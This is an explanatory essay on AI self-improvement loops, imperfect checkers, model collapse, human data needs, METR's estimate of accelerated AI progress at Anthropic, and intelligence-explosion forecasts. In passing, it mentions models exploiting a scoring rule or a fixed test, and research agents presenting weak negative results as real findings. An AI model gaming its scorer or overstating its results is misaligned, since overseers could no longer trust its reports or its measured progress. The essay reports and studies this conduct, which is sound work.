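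The most obvious possible cause is the majority vote. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the Solver's majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The two agreed on 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were getting harder, as intended, but this made the vote less reliable.

Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, though. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the model with 4 billion weights was still improving when only 49% were.

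Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, attribute R-Zero's decline to repetitive questions. R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the Challenger can avoid it by changing the nouns or reusing questions from earlier rounds. For example, a question about chickens and rabbits can need the same reasoning as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues had a model turn each question into a short program, then penalised questions whose programs resembled any from previous rounds. They also mixed some old questions into each new round. With these changes, the model with 4 billion weights kept improving for five rounds and reached a score of 52.6, while ordinary R-Zero fell back almost to its starting score.

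Using separate models to write and answer the questions also helped. When Huang and colleagues had one model do both, its score peaked after the first round, and its votes were less accurate from the start. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles without this problem, probably because it checks answers by running Python code, so the checks don't repeat the model's mistakes.

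### Where the gains level off

Other loops level off at different points. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which teaches models to use software tools, smaller models peaked around the third round, but a larger one was still improving after five. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about overhead images, had almost stopped improving by the sixth round, but it kept improving when the pool of questions doubled at each round. This suggests that the loop could still produce gains, but that it needed a supply of new questions to do so.

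Some researchers deliberately include human-written material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written questions, but its model can search an outside collection of information while answering. A loop like this can improve a model more than one that uses only the model's own output, though it still draws on what people have written.

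*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model makes real progress only when new data still contain something it can learn. A rising reward does not show that the model is improving, because it may be exploiting the scoring rule or recalling what it learned in pretraining. When the data contain nothing more to learn, further training is much like having the model copy itself, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026).

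The gains also seem to be rather local. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several self-training methods the material from 11 physics textbooks and tested the resulting models on two sets of problems. One set came from the textbooks, with the problems and their solutions removed from the training material. The other came from physics and astronomy olympiads. The researchers chose problems that the starting model, Qwen3-8B, rarely or never solved in eight attempts.

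| Method | Textbook problems solved | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17% | 0% |
| R-Zero | 30% | 4% |
| Best method in the comparison | 35% | 7% |

Qwen3-8B solved 62% of the olympiad problems when another AI system gave it hints based on the textbooks, without revealing the answers, so the problems were not simply too hard for it. The comparison is a little unfair to R-Zero, which generates its own questions and doesn't use the textbooks. But the methods that did use them also did poorly, and those whose progress the researchers tracked stopped improving well before they had used all the available computing.

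### What an imperfect checker lets through

A loop works less well as its tasks become harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts and 30% are right, the checker accepts all 300 right answers and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 81% of the accepted answers are right.

Now suppose the tasks get harder and only 5% of attempts are right. The checker accepts 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Only about 34% of the accepted answers are right, although the checker is exactly as good as before. In general, if a share *p* of attempts is right and the checker accepts a share *f* of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

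*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if 10% of wrong ones pass | If 1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

A checker that works well on easy tasks may therefore be useless on hard ones, where a model has the most to learn. An exact proof checker avoids this problem because *f* is zero, so every proof it accepts is valid no matter how rarely the model succeeds.

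*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had models train themselves on logic puzzles, using a noisy check of their own answers. The smallest model started with 7.8% of answers right and reached only 8.4%. A model four times as large improved its score by nearly a third. The paper estimates that a model had to start with about 30% of answers right before the check did more good than harm. That estimate comes from one kind of puzzle and one family of models, so the threshold could be quite different in other self-training setups.

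A loop can tolerate many random errors. Even in the example where only 34% of accepted answers are right, the checker has improved on the initial 5%. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because if the same wrong method passes every time, training will make the model use it more often in the next round. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a version of this in loops that reward a model for being confident, which reinforce the mistakes the model is surest about.

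An AI system can get a training signal by running its work instead of asking a model to judge it. In *SpecForge* (2026), a programming agent writes the tests that score its own code. This works because the computer runs the code, so a program that fails a test fails regardless of what the model thinks of it. Replacing the test results with the model's own judgement does not work. Tests don't guarantee stable training, however. Chen, Wang and Qu report a case in which a model trained on programming tasks with reliable tests improved at first, then got much worse, with performance sometimes falling almost to zero.

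### Does the loop teach anything new?

Even with a perfect checker, training can reward only answers that the model produces. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

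Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same happened with programming and with problems that included pictures.

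For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 40% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average success rate more than doubles, from 21% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will never solve B.

A model can reach the right number through a wrong argument, so lucky guesses are a concern. To check for them, the researchers read solutions to the hardest questions the models had solved. On one test, the base model solved 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

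By contrast, a small model that imitated the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. This is a problem for pure bootstrapping because it suggests that new abilities came more easily from a stronger model than from the model's own successes, and a system at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training follows a curriculum. The experiments in which models practised pairs of invented string functions and then solved longer chains also suggest this. They aren't conclusive, because the model already solved about 1% of chains of four before practising pairs, and it might have solved many more with enough attempts.

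AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can build skill from random weights. But a Go program can explore by making random legal moves, while a language model has to stay near what it already knows to find answers worth rewarding. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration methods, longer training, and letting models act over many turns in an environment. They leave open whether enough training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

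Making a rare success reliable may be as useful in practice as learning something new. A doctor might be helped by a model that finds the right treatment nine times in ten, but not by one that finds it once in 50 attempts. But in bootstrapping, each round could narrow the range of ideas available to the next.

### Model collapse

A more familiar worry about training on a model's own output is model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually degenerate.

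When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content can disappear by chance alone. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression. The successor then never learns it and can't pass it on. Over many generations, more and more rare content disappears, and common content takes its place.

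The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data in the training set each time, so that every new model is still trained on the rare expression, even if earlier models failed to produce it. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that no practical system has to be completely closed. Nobody knows the minimum amount of outside material needed to prevent the degradation.

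Keeping old data in training is a good reply to the fear that AI-written text will inevitably ruin future models, because it stops a model from forgetting. It is less helpful for making a system improve without people, since it doesn't teach the model anything missing from those data. A checker can do more because it adds information about which of the model's attempts are right. However, it can't restore kinds of answer that the model no longer produces, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of collapse contributed to R-Zero's decline.

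### Improving programs instead of weights

Some systems improve a program instead of the model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a program and a scoring function that people provide. Language models generate changes to the program, the scoring function tests the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve resembles the digital organisms that evolved logic functions, except that its mutations come from models trained on code instead of from chance.

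An earlier DeepMind system of this kind, FunSearch, found new results on the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be chosen from a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, AlphaEvolve improved scheduling in Google's data centres, simplified circuits in its AI chips, and found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in a neural network. AI is therefore helping to make later AI systems cheaper to train. But engineers still decide which program to improve and what counts as better, and the language model does not become a better programmer by doing the work.

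The Darwin Gödel Machine goes a step further, because the program it changes is its own. Its name comes partly from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin version uses tests:

1. It selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
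2. That agent edits a copy of its own code, for example to improve how it views files or corrects mistakes.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If it works, it joins the archive with its score.

Editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The archive also keeps weaker versions, in case one of them later leads to a better one.

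The four systems differ in what they can change and where their scores come from.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | What supplies the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights and the puzzles | Three kinds of puzzle and the reward rule | Python |
| R-Zero | The weights of two models and the questions | The reward rule and the filter | A vote among the Solver's answers |
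| AlphaEvolve | A program | The language models and the goal | A scoring function that people provide |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The pretrained model and the search procedure | Programming problems that people chose |

None of these systems changes its own criteria for improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu discuss a newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets the evaluation criteria evolve along with the agents. This could keep the loop going for longer, because a fixed test eventually becomes too easy or agents learn to exploit it. But if the agents and the test change together, it is harder to tell whether the agents are getting better or the test is getting easier.

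### Standing in for human judgement

Few tasks have a check as reliable as a Python interpreter or a proof checker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests that run a program, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. The survey finds that systems with better signals have generally improved themselves more, but describes this as a pattern in the papers, not a measured law.

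R-Zero checks answers by vote, which is less reliable than running Python, as Absolute Zero does. Even so, in Huang and colleagues' comparison, the model with 4 billion weights averaged 49.9 in mathematics after R-Zero and 46.4 after Absolute Zero. R-Zero had practised mathematics questions, so a weaker signal can help more if it comes from the subject being tested.

The least reliable training signals apply to the widest range of tasks. A model can give an opinion on a poem or a business plan, which a proof checker can't. But models don't seem to improve their work much by repeatedly revising it based on their own opinions. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The revisions changed less and less, and mostly reworded the existing text. A single outside check at the third revision led the models to make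 larger changes again.

People often still help judge the results of physical work. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) surveys 56 loops in which robots or self-driving systems improve themselves. In several of the robot loops, people rate the results or step in during practice. Other loops use an AI system that has learned to recognise success, sometimes from examples that people labelled. A camera can show whether a cup is on the shelf, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success, such as whether the cup can be chipped.

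A good checker also doesn't assess whether the task is worth doing. A loop could produce flawless proofs of theorems that nobody needs, and nothing in it would flag a problem. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish between judging a proposed line of research and deciding which questions deserve attention. There is no obvious test for the second skill, but the first is at least partly testable. In one test of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models were too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound.

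They conclude more broadly that every loop of this kind is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment", and that it can improve a system only as far as the substitute is good. A proof checker can almost perfectly replace a mathematician's judgement of whether a proof is valid. A vote among a model's own answers is a much poorer substitute for a teacher, and it works worst on the questions that are hardest for the model.

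## How much human work does AI development still need?

Models can generate their own exercises when a program or a proof checker can grade the answers. For most other work, companies still pay people to write the exercises and define a good answer. People also design the models, plan the experiments and choose which results to keep. Although some of this human work is shrinking quickly, other parts have become an industry.

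### Experts who write the lessons

Companies that supply training data used to rely on crowds of online workers for fairly simple jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how firms such as Scale AI have turned to qualified experts, who write demonstrations and build training environments. The start-up Mechanize builds its environments from real software systems. For Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models that its AI could learn from.

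AI companies were already paying large sums for human work in 2025. In October, Bloomberg reported that Project Mercury had more than 100 former bankers, earning $150 an hour. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, said the same month that it paid its contractors over $1.5 million a day. At its stated average rate of about $85 an hour, that pays for about 17,600 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 2,200 people working full-time. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments within a year.

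Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three reasons a company may buy data. It may want more of what it already has, better examples of skills its data already cover, or examples of skills its data leave out. The bankers were useful partly for the last reason, because finished spreadsheets are plentiful but don't show the steps somebody took to build them. Self-generated exercises help mainly with the amount of data, since a model can't easily invent realistic examples of work it has never seen.

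In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that this industry showed how much the models lacked. He reasoned that there would be little point in teaching them beforehand to use a web browser or a spreadsheet if they were about to start learning on the job, as people do, and that if they weren't, general AI wasn't close.

Patel's example was a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher pointed out that it would be easy to train a network to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because a job is full of small tasks that differ from one laboratory to the next, and nobody can set up a training run for each. Employers value people because people don't need a separate training run for every task.

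He also rejected the idea of automating AI research first and letting the automated researchers work out how to learn on the job. He thought a system without a child's ability to learn was very unlikely to solve a problem that people had worked on without success for most of a century.

The spending shows that companies still need experts, but it doesn't measure how much a model learns from each lesson. For example, training on Surge AI's fairly small set of programming tasks also improved a model's work on much longer projects. A company could therefore need fewer lessons per skill and still spend more every year, because it wants its models to do many more kinds of work.

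Experts also write many of the scoring rules. Forethought expects AI systems to take over more of this work by writing tests and rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. People can check that work as long as they understand the task better than the model does.

### Writing code and running experiments

The amount of code that people type is falling much faster. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The engineers now mostly direct and review the AI's work. Anthropic added that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

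Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated that an eightfold increase in code means coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. His estimated gain is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI did it instantly, the researcher would get twice as much done, since the other half of the work would take as long as before.

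Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but such a steep rise in six months is hard to explain by how the work was counted. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

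OpenAI's researchers are also using more AI. The top 10% of users among them went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows how useful they expect the agents to be, but not how much useful work the agents did.

Agents do best on tasks where their work is scored. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several cases in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including making small language models train faster. People raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 with scaffolds they built by hand, but agents have started to improve scaffolds too. AIDE², for example, changes the tools and instructions of an automated research loop, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that help.

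### Deciding what is worth doing

Research also involves choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it, and noticing when to give up. A benchmark can't easily measure these skills, because whoever wrote it has already made those choices.

Some researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends a good deal on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

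Kirgis and colleagues designed a better test, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then graded each resulting paper as they would a conference submission.

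The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these ideas on small datasets, some made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no major change of course after that. They regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, none of these reviews recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers broke the conference's length rules.

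This weakness is different from not being able to do the work. The agents had been told that their research was poor and had the resources to start again. A supervisor could have helped them a great deal by telling them on the second day that the dataset was too small.

The graders assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own methods. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same faults appeared, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them. But stronger models than the two tested have come out since, so the results are good evidence about agents in mid-2026 and weaker evidence about those in December.

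Agents can also choose their own research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose five questions and took each one through to a finished paper, with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences of human input that set the research area still mattered a lot. Changing them in trial runs changed the kind of research the agent produced.

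Patel now thinks that AI research can do without much of this judgement. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours but has shown little sign that it can open up new fields or ask deep questions. Mathematicians care about those things because they want to understand the subject. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model cheaper to train or more capable, and they can find out by trying it. An agent that tests thousands of ordinary ideas could be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

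This is plausible for work such as speeding up training, but less convincing for choosing what to measure. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were also AI research, and the agents failed at them because they couldn't identify which experiments would answer the question.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how these changes add up comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at a level equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

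METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
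| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for Anthropic | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

A speed of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included the company's most recent internal models, so outsiders who see only released models would notice less of a change.

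METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The two explanations have different implications, and the public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present speed-up, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which credits human research for an earlier jump in capability.

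METR also found that AI working entirely by itself can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" in that direction. For now, the speed-up comes from people and AI systems working together.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the reasons for crediting AI. Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can debate the 1.9 figure. Both figures also describe benchmark tasks with clear answers,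 and METR is unsure how far they apply to messier work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but researchers also use compute to run experiments. If AI lets them think up and code more experiments, the company has a good reason to buy more compute to run them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

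software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, the share due to AI falls below half. This matters to anyone who wants to slow AI research by limiting compute. It is less relevant to how much human work is needed, since neither the AI labour nor the extra compute involves people doing more work.

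### How much faster are the researchers?

If progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates their speedup in three steps.

Suppose better software and more training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. To double the total while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to supply three times as much as before. Cotra estimates the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

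Software progress depends in turn on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

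Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does a similar calculation from the opposite end. It roughly estimates that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, though it considered a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time. Both estimates suggest that saving a lot of labour speeds up progress modestly, but they use a similar simple model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

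Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company would meet if AI doubled the pace of progress compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

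### When does improvement feed on itself?

An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a single speed-up is not enough. Economists' models of research give a simple condition for improvements to accelerate in this way.

Let *A* be the level of AI software and *L* the amount of research effort. Suppose that *A* grows each year by a percentage proportional to

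*A*⁻ᵇ × *L*ᵃ

The number *b* measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. The number *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because twenty researchers get in one another's way more than ten do. If *L* stays the same while *A* rises, growth slows. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more compute.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives a growth rate proportional to

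*A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If *a* is greater than *b*, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If *a* is smaller, growth slows, even though AI does all the work. The table uses Greenblatt's 0.55 for *a* and three made-up values of *b*, and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| Value of *b* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
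|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.55 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.85 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |

The human share of the work affects the result through *L*. If AI still needs so much supervision that software four times as good only doubles the research effort, the exponent becomes *a*/2 − *b*. In the top row of the table this is 0.025, so each doubling takes almost as long as the one before. People who do a small but essential part of the research can therefore slow the whole loop.

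METR's estimate doesn't show whether *a* exceeds *b*. Useful new tools would speed up a company at first in either case, but the effect would fade if *b* were larger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is mild evidence for the faster case, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Continued acceleration through 2027, without a matching rise in compute, would be much better evidence.

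### Could a shortage of human data stop it?

The formula leaves out data. If models need thousands of human examples of every skill, automated researchers might run out of examples to train on long before they run out of ideas to test.

Forethought replies that a better learning method would need fewer examples. Such a method could be developed on AI research and then used for other jobs, since training methods transfer much better than trained networks do, as AlphaZero showed. If AI systems found a way to learn from as few examples as people do, a company could collect enough data on most jobs in a few months.

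Forethought expects human data to cause two delays. One comes from the quality of the data. At present, companies can improve it by drawing on what experts know. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples than any that exist. It can think for longer about each answer or set problems that are easier to check than to solve, but both methods cost more.

The other delay comes from new ideas. Models are so good at working with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist yet, and the new models could end up worse at AI research than the old ones. AI could write its own tutorials, but it would need a great many, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

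According to Forethought, neither delay would stop the acceleration, because each makes every later step harder by about the same amount. In the top row of the table, if each doubling took 50% longer, the first three would still get shorter, taking 18, 14.6 and 11.9 months. But this depends on the added difficulty staying the same. If every new technique were harder to teach than the last, the effect would be like a larger *b*, and the doubling times could lengthen.

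Forethought acknowledges a more serious problem with compute. Some discoveries only improve models trained with more compute and data. If training compute stopped growing, the same research effort might improve software only half as fast. That would halve the ratio of *a* to *b*, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

The argument is also weakest at the stage developers have reached, because it assumes that AI has already matched people at AI research. Forethought thinks a lack of data could plausibly delay that. There is plenty of code to learn from, but very little data shows how a good researcher decides an approach isn't working. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at making that judgment. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for every part of the job, so the next experts to produce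 training material may be AI researchers themselves.

### What forecasters expect

Patel changed his mind in November 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In effect, he has accepted the way out he rejected in December 2025.

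In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he keeps part of the earlier argument, that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less useful at work. But he no longer thinks they need those abilities to do AI research. Progress in mathematics persuaded him that a system can make important discoveries without learning as a child does.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to two forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Erdil still expects progress in the meantime, and thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

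In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but give no dates. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think the effects of AI will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on these advances. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones.

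All three worked on the study of unpublished papers, which is some of the best evidence for that gap. Patel's forecast depends on the gap mattering little in AI research, because so much of that research can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If the original authors start accepting the results, the case that research still needs a large share of human work will be much weaker.
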